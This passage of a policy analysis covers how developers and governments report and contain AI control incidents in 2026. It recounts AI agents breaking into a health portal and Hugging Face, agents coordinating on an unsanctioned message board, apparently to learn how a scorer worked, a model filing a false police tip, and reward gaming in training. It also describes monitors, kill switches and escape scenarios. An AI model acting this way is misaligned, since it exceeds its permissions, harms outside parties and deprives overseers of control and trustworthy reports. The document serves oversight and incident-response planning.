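| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach after reviewing old runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox for tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the weakness and tells the national cyber security centre | 88 |
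| About 19 September | The prime minister's office, the cyber security coordinator and the AI Safety Institute have all been informed | 92 |

Many news reports, including Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, put the time between the breach and OpenAI's email at 84 days. That figure seems to count from the American date of the breach, 18 June, to the Australian date of the email. If both events are dated in the same country's time, the interval is 83 days.

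Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that there was no notification until 10 September, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). He also said that investigators would ask why the government's own systems had not detected the breach. Both complaints seem fair. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and then at least 29 to report it, and the government took another nine days to inform the people in charge of a national response.

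Several of these delays had simple causes. OpenAI emailed an address that also receives hoaxes and that staff checked once a day. The email described a "security vulnerability", so staff reasonably began by testing whether the weakness was real. Nobody was required to decide whether an AI agent acting against its operator's intentions called for a different response.

A developer can avoid much of this with a short first notice, by phone and in writing, to the affected organisation's security team and the national cyber authority. The developer should begin the notice by stating that an AI system caused the incident, whether it is still running, which outside systems it touched, and what the developer doesn't yet know. The full analysis can follow. The receiving government needs a phone number that someone answers at night and a rule that any report of an AI acting outside its limits goes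 to the national coordinator the same day, even if nobody has confirmed it yet.

### Who must report, and how fast

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, so its reporting duty does not yet apply as of early December 2026. The European Union's AI Act requires reports "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice sets the deadlines in days. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, but Meta has declined.

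| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | European Union, AI Act and code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who reports | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| To whom | State Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
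| Usual deadline after discovery | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |

In California, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The state can fine large developers up to $1 million for each violation. New York's maximum fine will be $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

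The definitions matter at least as much as the deadlines. Under SB 53, a "critical safety incident" is one of four things:

- theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
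- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

New York's legislature amended the RAISE Act in 2026 to follow California's definitions closely. The European definition of a serious incident covers death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; and breaches of fundamental-rights law.

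No US federal law in force appears to require a developer to report a control incident. The US agencies' October practices are voluntary, as is the agreement that technology executives signed with President Trump in September. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 provides for a 72-hour reporting deadline, but it applies to operators of critical infrastructure that suffer an attack and depends on an implementing rule. A hospital might have to report that an agent had broken in, but the agent's developer would not. A Senate bill of September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, named loss of control among the risks for the Department of Energy to evaluate, but it creates no duty unless Congress passes it.

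### Testing the rules against real delays

The Medicare breach would probably not have triggered a report in California. Nobody died or was injured, the damage was far below the catastrophic threshold, and the published accounts do not describe the agent deceiving OpenAI. The European code is more likely to cover it, as a cybersecurity breach. A developer could still object that the agent was an internal model, that the portal was in Australia and that the harm was not serious.

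If all three sets of rules had applied, and assuming OpenAI discovered the breach on 12 August, its report would have been due by 15 August in New York, 17 August under the European code and 27 August in California. The report would have come between 14 and 26 days sooner. The rules would not have shortened the 54 days before the discovery, because all three deadlines run from the day the developer discovers the incident. The report would also have gone to authorities in Sacramento, New York or Brussels. None of the three sets of rules requires a developer to tell the organisation whose system its AI entered, although data-protection law may require this if personal information leaks.

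In Philadelphia, detection took up even more of the delay. On 18 July an Anthropic model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a police website. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* both report that Anthropic found it on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. Neither California's law nor New York's covers the event, since the tip went to a spam folder and hurt nobody. If they did, the nine days from discovery to notification would meet California's deadline but miss New York's. The police still called the delay unacceptable, and if the tip had reached detectives, it could have wasted their time or cast suspicion on an innocent person.

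The evidence about Google is weaker. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion article by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, says Google took roughly four months to confirm that Gemini had breached three companies in May. The article does not separate the time Google needed to find the breaches from the time it took to tell anyone. Planners should treat the figure as approximate until Google or the companies publish dates.

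Anthropic's searches show why incidents take so long to discover. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 evaluation runs and found three incidents, the earliest from April, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. The review missed a fourth, from January, which Anthropic found only in August while gathering records for an outside evaluator. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A monitor that wrongly flagged 1% of those would produce about 4.8 million false alarms, so Anthropic began with a simpler filter for signs of internet access.

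Lawmakers could close much of this gap by requiring developers to look for incidents. A rule might give them seven days to check any run in which an agent could reach the internet. Together with a 72-hour reporting deadline, this would cut the longest permitted delay to about ten days for any incident the check found. The check would cost money and miss some cases. But organisations commonly keep detailed logs for only 90 days, as the TechRadar article points out, and when OpenAI's email arrived in Australia, a log of the incident kept for 90 days would have been a week from deletion.

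### Whether to report near misses

A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but could foreseeably have done so. The false police tip was arguably a near miss. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden filling in forms, so it is debatable whether the model broke a limit. Most reporting duties exclude near misses. The last item on California's list comes closest to covering them, because it can make a deceptive model reportable before the model has hurt anyone.

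The best argument for collecting near misses is that serious events are too rare to learn from. The false-alarm calculation above depended on knowing that agents break their limits in one task out of 10,000. Nobody can estimate the real rate if developers report only disasters. Aviation has the same problem, and since the 1970s American pilots have been able to report their mistakes to NASA, which removes their names. The regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report within ten days.

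There are also good reasons to be cautious. If a developer forwarded every alarm from the single monitor in the example, an agency would receive about 1,000 reports a week, nearly all of them worthless. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a presentation at a workshop in May, advises against deadlines too short for thorough analysis. It also distinguishes incident reporting, a formal notice to an authority, from information sharing, a continuing exchange among developers, researchers and governments. If telling another company about a weakness automatically created a legal duty to report it, companies might share less. The distinction is useful even though the slides describe the work of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members would have to file the reports and so have an interest in lighter rules.

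Secrecy is also sometimes justified, since a detailed report about a weak server would help the next attacker. OpenAI's voluntary reporting framework, published six days after its email to Australia, puts incidents that affect third parties on a "Slow Track". It promises only an initial notice "as soon as possible", according to Tom's Hardware. Security is a reason to delay publication, but not to delay telling the server's owner, who can repair it. SB 53 takes a better approach by exempting incident reports from California's public records law, so the state can receive details without publishing them.

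Liability is a harder problem. A non-profit sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, and the Australian government has sought advice on whether the Medicare breach involved any offences. A company's lawyers may conclude that it is safest not to search old records too thoroughly. Legislators can reduce this incentive by barring courts from using a near-miss report as evidence against the company that filed it, while still allowing evidence from other sources. Full immunity would go too far, because a careless developer could then escape liability by filing a report.

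On balance, a near-miss scheme seems worthwhile if it is confidential, separate from the regulator that issues fines, and limited to cases that a person has checked. Developers could send these cases in monthly batches and reserve urgent notices for agents that have reached an outside system or are still running. Companies that deploy agents should take part too, because they can see what an agent did inside their own systems.

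The first sign that such a scheme is failing may be a lack of reports. According to the TechRadar article, four developers disclosed roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions between July and October 2026, but the article counted more than 80 from their reports and other documented cases. An agency should ask why a large developer has reported nothing for months when its competitors report regularly. It should also record who found each incident and how many days after it happened. If outsiders keep finding incidents that developers have missed, the developers' monitoring is not working, even if they file every report on time.

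## Stopping a dangerous AI at its developer

If an AI agent that caused an incident is still running on its developer's computers, the developer can usually act faster than any government, because its engineers control the machines and can look for other copies. NIST, the NSA and CISA wrote their guidance of 16 October 2026 for this situation, mainly for agents that work on long tasks with little human supervision.

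### What the American agencies recommend

The agencies' ten practices for control incidents cover five stages, from preparing to reporting. In these incidents the AI system is the source of the trouble, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident a computer system is the target. The National Law Review gives examples that need not involve hacking, such as an agent that moves machinery, contacts outsiders or makes a payment without authorisation.

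The definition excludes actions that an attacker directed, so it leaves out an agent hijacked by instructions planted in a web page. This distinction is useful to an investigator, because a hijacked agent needs a different fix from one that departs from its task unprompted. But engineers who have just received an alert can't tell which kind they are dealing with, so a developer's plan should cover both and leave the classification until later.

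The guidance is voluntary, but according to The National Law Review, its practices are likely to become a benchmark for whether a developer acted reasonably, and its definitions are likely to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits.

### What a developer should have ready

A developer needs someone on duty at all hours with the authority to stop a run without asking permission. A different person should approve restarts. An unnecessary stop wastes some computing time, so a duty engineer can reasonably order one on weak evidence. A premature restart could harm outsiders, so a manager whose product is late should not be the one to approve it.

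The agencies also recommend scoring incidents by severity, which spares the duty engineer from working out a response from scratch. The hypothetical scale below shows how a developer can decide the first step for each level in advance.

| Level | What has happened | First step | Who takes it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | An agent tries to pass a limit and fails | Pause that run and save its logs | Monitoring software |
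| 2 | An agent passes a limit inside the developer's network | Stop all runs of the same task | Duty engineer |
| 3 | An agent reaches an outside system without permission | Stop all runs of the same model and call the system's owner | Duty engineer, who then wakes an executive |
| 4 | Agents control the tools for stopping them, or a copy is running elsewhere | Disconnect the whole cluster and call the national authority | Duty engineer, who then wakes the chief executive |

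The stop mechanism has to reach every relevant copy of the model. A developer may be running one model in thousands of tests on machines that different teams manage, so it needs a current list of runs that engineers can search by model, task and machine. Ending a run isn't enough if the agent has obtained passwords or left code behind, so the agencies also recommend revoking credentials and rebuilding the affected machines.

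Saul (2026), who manages the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, recommends drawing up a containment decision tree in advance. It should record what an organisation can isolate without breaking its other services, and the consequences of doing nothing. Japan's AI Safety Institute warns that an organisation that can't determine the extent of an AI incident may suspend far more than it needs to. A developer can test its readiness by starting harmless agents in several clusters, ordering a stop and counting how many are still running ten minutes later.

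Stopping an agent can destroy the evidence of what it did, especially if engineers wipe the machine. The agencies want developers to keep the model's weights, its saved versions, the network logs and records of any actions that the system rejected. People should verify the key facts, and any AI model that helps them should come from a different family than the one under investigation. Keeping this evidence is also risky because somebody could steal the weights. OpenAI encrypted the research model behind the Hugging Face breach and barred its researchers from using it.

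The National Law Review suggests that, where appropriate, companies run investigations under a lawyer's direction so that they can keep the results confidential in court. This may conflict with giving victims timelines and transcripts, which the agencies want developers to do. A developer should decide before an incident which factual records it will hand over even if the investigation is confidential.

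The duty to notify extends to everyone whose systems the agent compromised or exploited, even if they were not its final target. The agencies treat this duty as separate from the legal reporting deadlines. They also invite voluntary reports of control incidents and near misses to NIST and the NSA.

Mitiga's co-founder objects in TechRadar that the guidance leaves victims exposed. By his count, about half of the incidents at AI companies reached an outside party. He is right that the agencies wrote for developers and gave little help to a hospital or software company that finds someone else's agent in its network. For instance, they tell a developer to revoke only the credentials it controls, so the victim has to cancel its own and search for anything the agent left behind. The agencies do tell developers to notify victims. A potential victim can prepare by publishing a security contact that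 someone answers at night and keeping logs that no agent can alter.

The agencies recommend that the developer rebuild from clean copies, fix the weaknesses, and check that the monitors, network limits and shutdown controls work before agents resume work. The developer should then replay the incident to see whether the new controls would have caught it, and record the remaining risk. If the incident happened during training, the recovery must not reward the behaviour or make it harder to detect. In February 2026 Anthropic noticed a model gaming its rewards during training. The company discarded three days of work and resumed from a version saved before the model had learned the behaviour, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

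### The Hugging Face breach as a test of response

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with a test called ExploitGym, and had reduced their usual safeguards to do so. It intended the agents to work alone and without internet access, but roughly 1,200 of them exchanged messages on an improvised board and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated with another research group, Redwood Research.

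The timeline below relies mainly on the technical report that OpenAI published in August. Times are in UTC.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | Responders trace a security alert to ExploitGym; on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 5–7 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds that an internal service has been compromised, rebuilds it and resumes testing |
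| 8 July | Agents regain internet access |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | OpenAI receives an alert at 12:03 and begins stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack, tells Hugging Face and blocks ExploitGym |
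| 21 July | OpenAI publicly discloses its involvement |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the family of research models mainly responsible |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it paused some training for two weeks |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report; METR and Redwood publish theirs |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts a large training run that it had held back |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. The most serious was the sighting in late May. Unauthorised internet access is level 3 on the invented scale, so the duty engineer would have stopped every run of that model about six weeks before the attack. It's easy to design a scale that fits a past event, and a developer with tens of thousands of agents would also have to deal with many minor alarms. But the leaders who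 handled the July outage did not know that the message board existed, so a rule that any unauthorised internet access is reported straight to the duty engineer would probably have helped.

The advice on 27 June is easier to understand, because agents in ExploitGym are told to attack software, so signs of an attack could look like the assigned work. Stopping that run might not have prevented the breach either, because the attack came from runs that OpenAI launched from 7 July onwards. It would have helped only if OpenAI had then waited to resume until it understood what the agents were doing.

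OpenAI stopped and repaired the system on 5 July but restarted it too soon. Its staff had blocked the known weaknesses and removed shared credentials, yet agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July. Testing the network limits before restarting, a step the agencies later advised, might have exposed the remaining gap. Rebuilding the service also did not change the research model, which OpenAI had trained while agents were using the unauthorised message board.

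OpenAI noticed the agents again too late to protect Hugging Face, whose security team had already detected and stopped the intrusion. OpenAI's alert came about eight days after agents first extracted secrets from Hugging Face's servers, and it concerned activity inside OpenAI's own network. Staff linked this activity to the intrusion on 20 July, when they found stolen credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced. Whenever a company discloses an attack by an unidentified AI agent, every frontier developer should check whether one of its own recent runs was responsible, as well as whether it was a victim.

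On 19 July responders took 5 hours and 34 minutes to begin stopping the tests. In that time agents read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's systems and created an administrator account. Under a new rule in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), responders to the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Applied on 19 July, the rule would have meant a pause by 12:33, about two hours before the agents read the secrets. However, the alert began as a report of unusual account activity, which might not have received the highest severity rating.

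Stopping the research models everywhere took longer. Staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down everything running on that family of models, but they later found another, little-used version and shut it down on 29 July. The delay looks more like the result of an incomplete list of versions than a fault in the shutdown mechanism. OpenAI is now developing tools that will let responders halt evaluations across the company by type of agent or task.

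OpenAI informed the public quickly, but its first explanation was incomplete. OpenAI (2026) said on 21 July that the models had broken in to obtain test solutions, but METR later found that the attack seemed to be aimed mainly at learning how the automated scorer worked. Anthropic said in July that three break-ins by its own models were closer to operational failures, but concluded after a longer investigation that the models had also shown biased reasoning and recklessness. An early public statement should therefore focus on what the agents did and whether they are still running, and leave their motives for later.

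METR's report is the best outside evidence about the agents' behaviour, but it does not verify OpenAI's account of the response, because both sides had agreed to leave OpenAI's own investigation and repairs out of the inquiry. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment, though they used about $400,000 of free access to its models. OpenAI could redact non-public information. METR acknowledges that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators influenced some decisions about drafting and redaction.

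According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigators to examine whether a developer's fixes address the causes of an incident. That could take weeks or months, though a narrower inquiry could establish the basic facts sooner. Anthropic has signed a broader agreement with METR for its own incidents. The agreement initially lasts eight weeks and allows employees to share confidential information.

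The UK's AI Security Institute appears to have contained a similar problem faster. In its July tests, agents reportedly took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%), and staff reportedly isolated the machines within an hour of detection. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet, to which the testers had deliberately connected it. OpenAI took more than five times as long just to begin stopping its tests, but it was running far more agents and did not know at first what had caused the alert. To judge a response, a planner also needs to know how much time passed between the first unsanctioned action and its detection.

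### How OpenAI and Anthropic paused and restarted

After stopping the agents involved, a developer has to decide how much other work to suspend. OpenAI first paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use internet-connected tools, then reviewed each type of work separately, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks, on its latest models intended for release.

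The breach was only part of the reason. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in its unreleased model Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI's safety framework required it to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place. OpenAI told journalists that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

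Anthropic at first seemed to take the opposite course. In mid-August it said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 31 August it disclosed that it had paused some testing and training. The two statements are compatible because Anthropic had stopped particular activities rather than all work on a model, but outsiders could easily have concluded in mid-August that nothing had stopped.

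| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Work paused | Research runs with code or internet tools; two weeks of reinforcement learning on models intended for release; its largest planned run, for longer | External hacking tests of unreleased models; internal ones briefly; higher-risk training environments for several weeks |
| Safeguards before resuming | Stronger isolation and network limits; wider monitoring; more evidence of good behaviour | Monitors that can block an escape attempt; stronger isolation; commitments from outside testers |
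| Work still on hold when announced | Some smaller experimental runs, on 1 September | Some high-risk training environments, on 31 August |

A broad pause is safer while nobody knows how the agents got out. Reviewing each type of work separately lets harmless research resume first. A narrow pause makes sense when the developer has identified the fault. In Anthropic's incidents, an outside testing partner had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic has since asked such partners to verify before every evaluation that the environment is closed, to tell the model what it must not touch, and to monitor it in real time.

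Anthropic also wants testers to confirm that each task has a solution. OpenAI's experience supports this. Before the breach, its models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Removing impossible tasks would probably take fewer resources than the new monitoring, which OpenAI estimates will use about 20% as much computing power as the runs it monitors.

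Both companies tested whether their new safeguards would have caught the earlier incidents. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably detected the behaviour, but another set of monitors, which reviews records afterwards, would have missed its most serious incident. These tests are useful, but a monitor that catches a known incident may still miss a different one.

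Evidence about the models themselves is harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a test that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving their task. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the July breach, did so in 56% of trials without its production safeguards, while Astra never did. Anthropic recreated part of its worst incident and found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic cautions that models may behave differently in the real world than in a simulation. These results could support a limited restart with monitoring, but not one that relies on the model's good behaviour alone.

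Both companies set their own conditions and decided for themselves when they had met them. Both were preparing for expected stock-market listings. Each risked falling behind the other while it paused, which is one argument for an industry-wide slowdown. A developer can make its decision more credible by writing the restart conditions before the pause begins and having someone outside the project check them. Anthropic did something similar in April, before the July incidents, when it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its old job.

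Problems with a restart may show up quickly, as they did on 8 July, or only in smaller decisions that nobody reviews. Anthropic found that its staff had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, so those environments stayed in use longer. A developer should record every warning that its staff dismiss after a restart and have a second person recheck a sample each week. If many of the rechecked warnings were correct, the developer should pause the work again.

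## Deciding who leads the response in government

A developer can stop its own agents without government help, but it can't tell hospitals to prepare for a power cut, coordinate the police or decide what the public should hear. Someone in government has to lead that work. If officials wait until an alert arrives to choose that person, they may lose the hours when containment is easiest.

Governments have three main options. They can treat an AI emergency as a kind of cyber incident, handle it through the system they use for floods and pandemics, or create a body that deals only with AI.

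| Option | Case for it | How it can fail | Early sign of failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extend cyber arrangements | Analysts already work at night, read network logs and know companies' security teams | They look for an intruder and a weak system, and may overlook other kinds of harm | Staff test the weakness before anyone asks whether the AI is still running |
| Use the general crisis system | Coordinators can bring in health, energy, police and local government | Officials may wait for visible damage, and few of them know the AI companies | Coordinators have no night-time number for a frontier developer |
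| Create a dedicated AI body | Specialists understand the models and can watch for trouble in advance | The body may have no authority over other departments, and may lose staff when attention fades | Its experts raise an alarm, then wait for another agency to act |

The cyber option is the quickest to set up. In July 2026 the White House (2026) announced GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse that uses existing authorities and resources to help infrastructure companies and open-source software groups find and patch weaknesses. Many of the 2026 control incidents were break-ins, which cyber staff know how to investigate. However, patching a victim's server does not stop the agent that broke into it.

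A dedicated body is harder to staff. Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) argues that keeping hundreds of specialists at competitive salaries would be too expensive for the US government. Federal hiring typically takes months, which is too slow for a crisis in which days matter. The paper therefore recommends bringing in outside experts for short periods. Officials would have to arrange contracts and security clearances beforehand. They would also have to check for conflicts of interest, because some of the best-informed experts work for the company whose system may be out of control.

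For most governments, the best arrangement is probably for the general crisis system to lead, with cyber staff protecting networks and a small AI unit taking the first call and having authority over the first few steps. The United States has more reason to build a large permanent unit because most of the leading developers are based there.

### The case for an emergency unit

Wasil and colleagues recommended a dedicated unit in 2024. They considered three threats: an AI that escapes control, a foreign actor who steals a model's weights, and users who defeat a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. For each, they asked how federal officials would detect and respond to it, and what the officials lacked.

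In the loss-of-control scenario, the developer's alarmed employees don't know whom to call, and the national security officials who could act are mostly concerned with misuse and competition with China. A government could therefore fail to act even if it had sufficient powers.

Wasil and colleagues made ten recommendations. The government would get information earlier by regularly interviewing developers' employees, running a hotline staffed by people trained in AI threats, and placing auditors inside companies, like the resident inspectors at nuclear plants. It would prepare to act on that information by setting up an emergency unit, writing plans with triggers, holding drills and dividing responsibilities clearly among agencies. The other three recommendations were to train more officials, protect model weights and coordinate with other countries.

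The unit would forecast dangerous capabilities, coordinate departments and alert national security advisers, but these duties do not include taking command. A president who created the unit would still have to name the person who decides what to do after an alert, so the recommendation about dividing responsibilities may matter more than the one to create the unit.

### From detection to containment

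*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), describes the path of an alert in three stages.

| Stage | Weakness they found | What they recommend |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detection | Developers do most of the testing and monitoring, with little outside checking, and models may behave differently in tests | A shared definition of loss of control, agreed criteria for detecting it, better benchmarks and tracking of compute |
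| Escalation | Developers' safety frameworks differ, and no clear threshold separates an incident from an emergency | Escalation protocols that developers rehearse, possible mandatory reporting, and protected channels for employees |
| Containment | Firewalls and malware detection are essential but may be insufficient | Rapid and flexible containment measures, more research and stronger security for model weights |

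The choice of lead agency matters most during escalation. An engineer may be sure that something is wrong but not know whether it is urgent enough to alert a minister. Somani and colleagues address their recommendations to governments in general, so each country has to decide which office receives the alert and who can act on it.

One way to decide who leads is to assign a named official to each warning level. On the six-level scale proposed by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, for example, a level 2 alert could go to the AI unit's duty officer, level 3 to the head of the lead agency and level 4 to the head of government. The duty officer should be able to pass an alert upwards without having to prove its level.

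Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. This is another reason to keep the threshold for the first call low.

### China's general emergency system

China handles AI emergencies through a framework called "One Plan, Three Systems", which dates from the early 2000s. The "plan" is the set of emergency plans that each level of government keeps. The "three systems" are the institutions that respond, the procedures they follow and the laws that authorise them. According to Zhang and colleagues, the framework defines responsibilities, lets governments mobilise resources quickly and requires preparation.

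TC260's guidelines for generative AI follow the four phases of the Emergency Response Law and set out ten categories of incident and four levels of severity. The table compares the guidelines' measures for AI providers with those that Zhang and colleagues' frontier safety policies would add.

| Phase | What the guidelines ask of AI providers | What a frontier safety policy would add |
| --- | --- | --- |
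| Prevention and preparedness | Invest in preparation before an emergency | Thresholds of dangerous capability, with safeguards for each |
| Monitoring and early warning | Monitor continuously, with automated checks of inputs and outputs | Tests at set intervals to see whether a model has crossed a threshold |
| Response and rescue | Act swiftly | Outside the core proposal |
| Recovery and reconstruction | Assess their own response | Outside the core proposal |

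A developer might commit to testing whether each new model can copy itself to another machine, and to cutting the model off from the internet if it can. Zhang and colleagues want regulators to require both the policies and the evaluations for catastrophic risk. Chinese developers can already follow a voluntary framework from Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI. It uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risks, and crossing a red line can lead to restrictions on further development.

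Zhang and colleagues also point out that the European code of practice requires developers to define at least one tier of capability that no current model has reached, and to estimate when their models might pass the highest tier. A government that received such an estimate would have time to train staff and choose a lead agency.

The proposal would give China's emergency system better triggers for AI, but it does less to settle who takes charge after one is met. Chinese law generally makes local governments responsible for the first response, and a higher level of government takes over when an emergency crosses their boundaries. The central government would therefore be responsible from the start for an AI running in data centres in two provinces, but a local official who treated it as a local fault could delay the response.

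### The Australian proposal

Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler of Good Ancestors, an Australian policy charity, want their government to amend its national crisis framework. In *Australia needs an AI crisis plan*, published by Open Forum, they call China the only country with a national plan for responding to an AI crisis. That seems to give China too much credit, since Zhang and colleagues consider its preparations for catastrophe underdeveloped.

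Australia's framework gives each listed hazard a lead minister, a coordinating department and a national plan, but AI isn't listed. The National AI Plan of December 2025 commits the government to handling AI incidents within this framework. Grundy and Sadler fear that officials will default to the cyber arrangements, under which the cybersecurity minister leads and the Department of Home Affairs coordinates.

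Critics of using Australia's cyber plan for AI emergencies object that Australia defines a cyber incident by its effect on the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems or data. An AI that helps someone make a biological weapon affects none of these. They say the same of a model that escapes and copies itself, because the harm comes from its own behaviour. This second example is weaker, because a model that copies itself onto someone else's computers has usually compromised them, so the cyber definition would often apply. The cyber plan could still bring the wrong people together, because the owner of the computers can't explain or correct the model.

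Grundy and Sadler propose three changes:

- The crisis framework should list AI incidents as a separate category, with a dedicated plan.
- AI companies, data-centre operators and independent experts should join the National Coordination Mechanism, which brings government and industry together in a crisis.
- The government should review its critical-infrastructure law to make sure that it covers providers of high-end compute.

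The plan would set out who can authorise each response, such as restricting access to a model, rolling back a service or isolating the affected systems. It would also record which essential services depend on the AI. The people involved would get to know one another through existing industry networks before an emergency.

After the Medicare statistics portal was breached in June 2026, OpenAI emailed a public inbox, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. If OpenAI had already belonged to the coordination mechanism, it would probably have known whom to phone, and the news might have arrived in one day. The mechanism would not have helped OpenAI find the breach sooner.

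The company that developed a model knows it best, but may want to protect its own reputation or keep a profitable service running. The government should therefore require the company's technical advice but let an official make the decisions. Grundy and Sadler ask for clarity about who can authorise which actions, but don't say which minister should lead.

### The American "Super Intelligence Force"

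President Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October 2026. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to the president and his chief of staff.

According to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), the Force is to coordinate federal work on AI, review how agencies learn of breaches and other failures, and recommend improvements to the government's response, including ones that need no new powers. It must also report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities and on the federal role in overseeing it. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) counts the 120 days from the charter's adoption on 15 October, so the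 report is due by 12 February 2027.

The Force's first case came from Anthropic. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a test in which a model was supposed to complete a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic reported the episode itself. The Force then told developers to disclose incidents immediately. Its leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

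At the first meeting, the leaders commissioned a study from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". They also divided the work among committees. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reports that Michael leads the one on reporting and response, Kupor the one on critical infrastructure and Ferguson the one on law enforcement. Michael is to design a system for developers to give early warning of breaches and other problems. NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* reports that the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

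By 12 November Michael was describing progress on national standards for reporting, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. The task force also discussed how to encourage infrastructure companies to report attacks without fear of legal consequences. This was urgent because a 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats was due to expire in December. Michael had also promised to publish all the laws that apply to AI developers by mid-November, according to Reuters' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*, but it is unclear whether the task force did so.

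The most concrete result came on 3 December, when the Force met six companies that had signed the September accord. The companies agreed to form internal safety-monitoring teams and hire external auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The accord is voluntary, and auditors hired by the companies are less useful to the government than the inspectors Wasil and colleagues proposed, unless the auditors can report directly to officials.

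All this is a start on reporting, but the announcements do not establish who would command the response to an escaped AI. The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI emergencies, points out that "reporting is not response".

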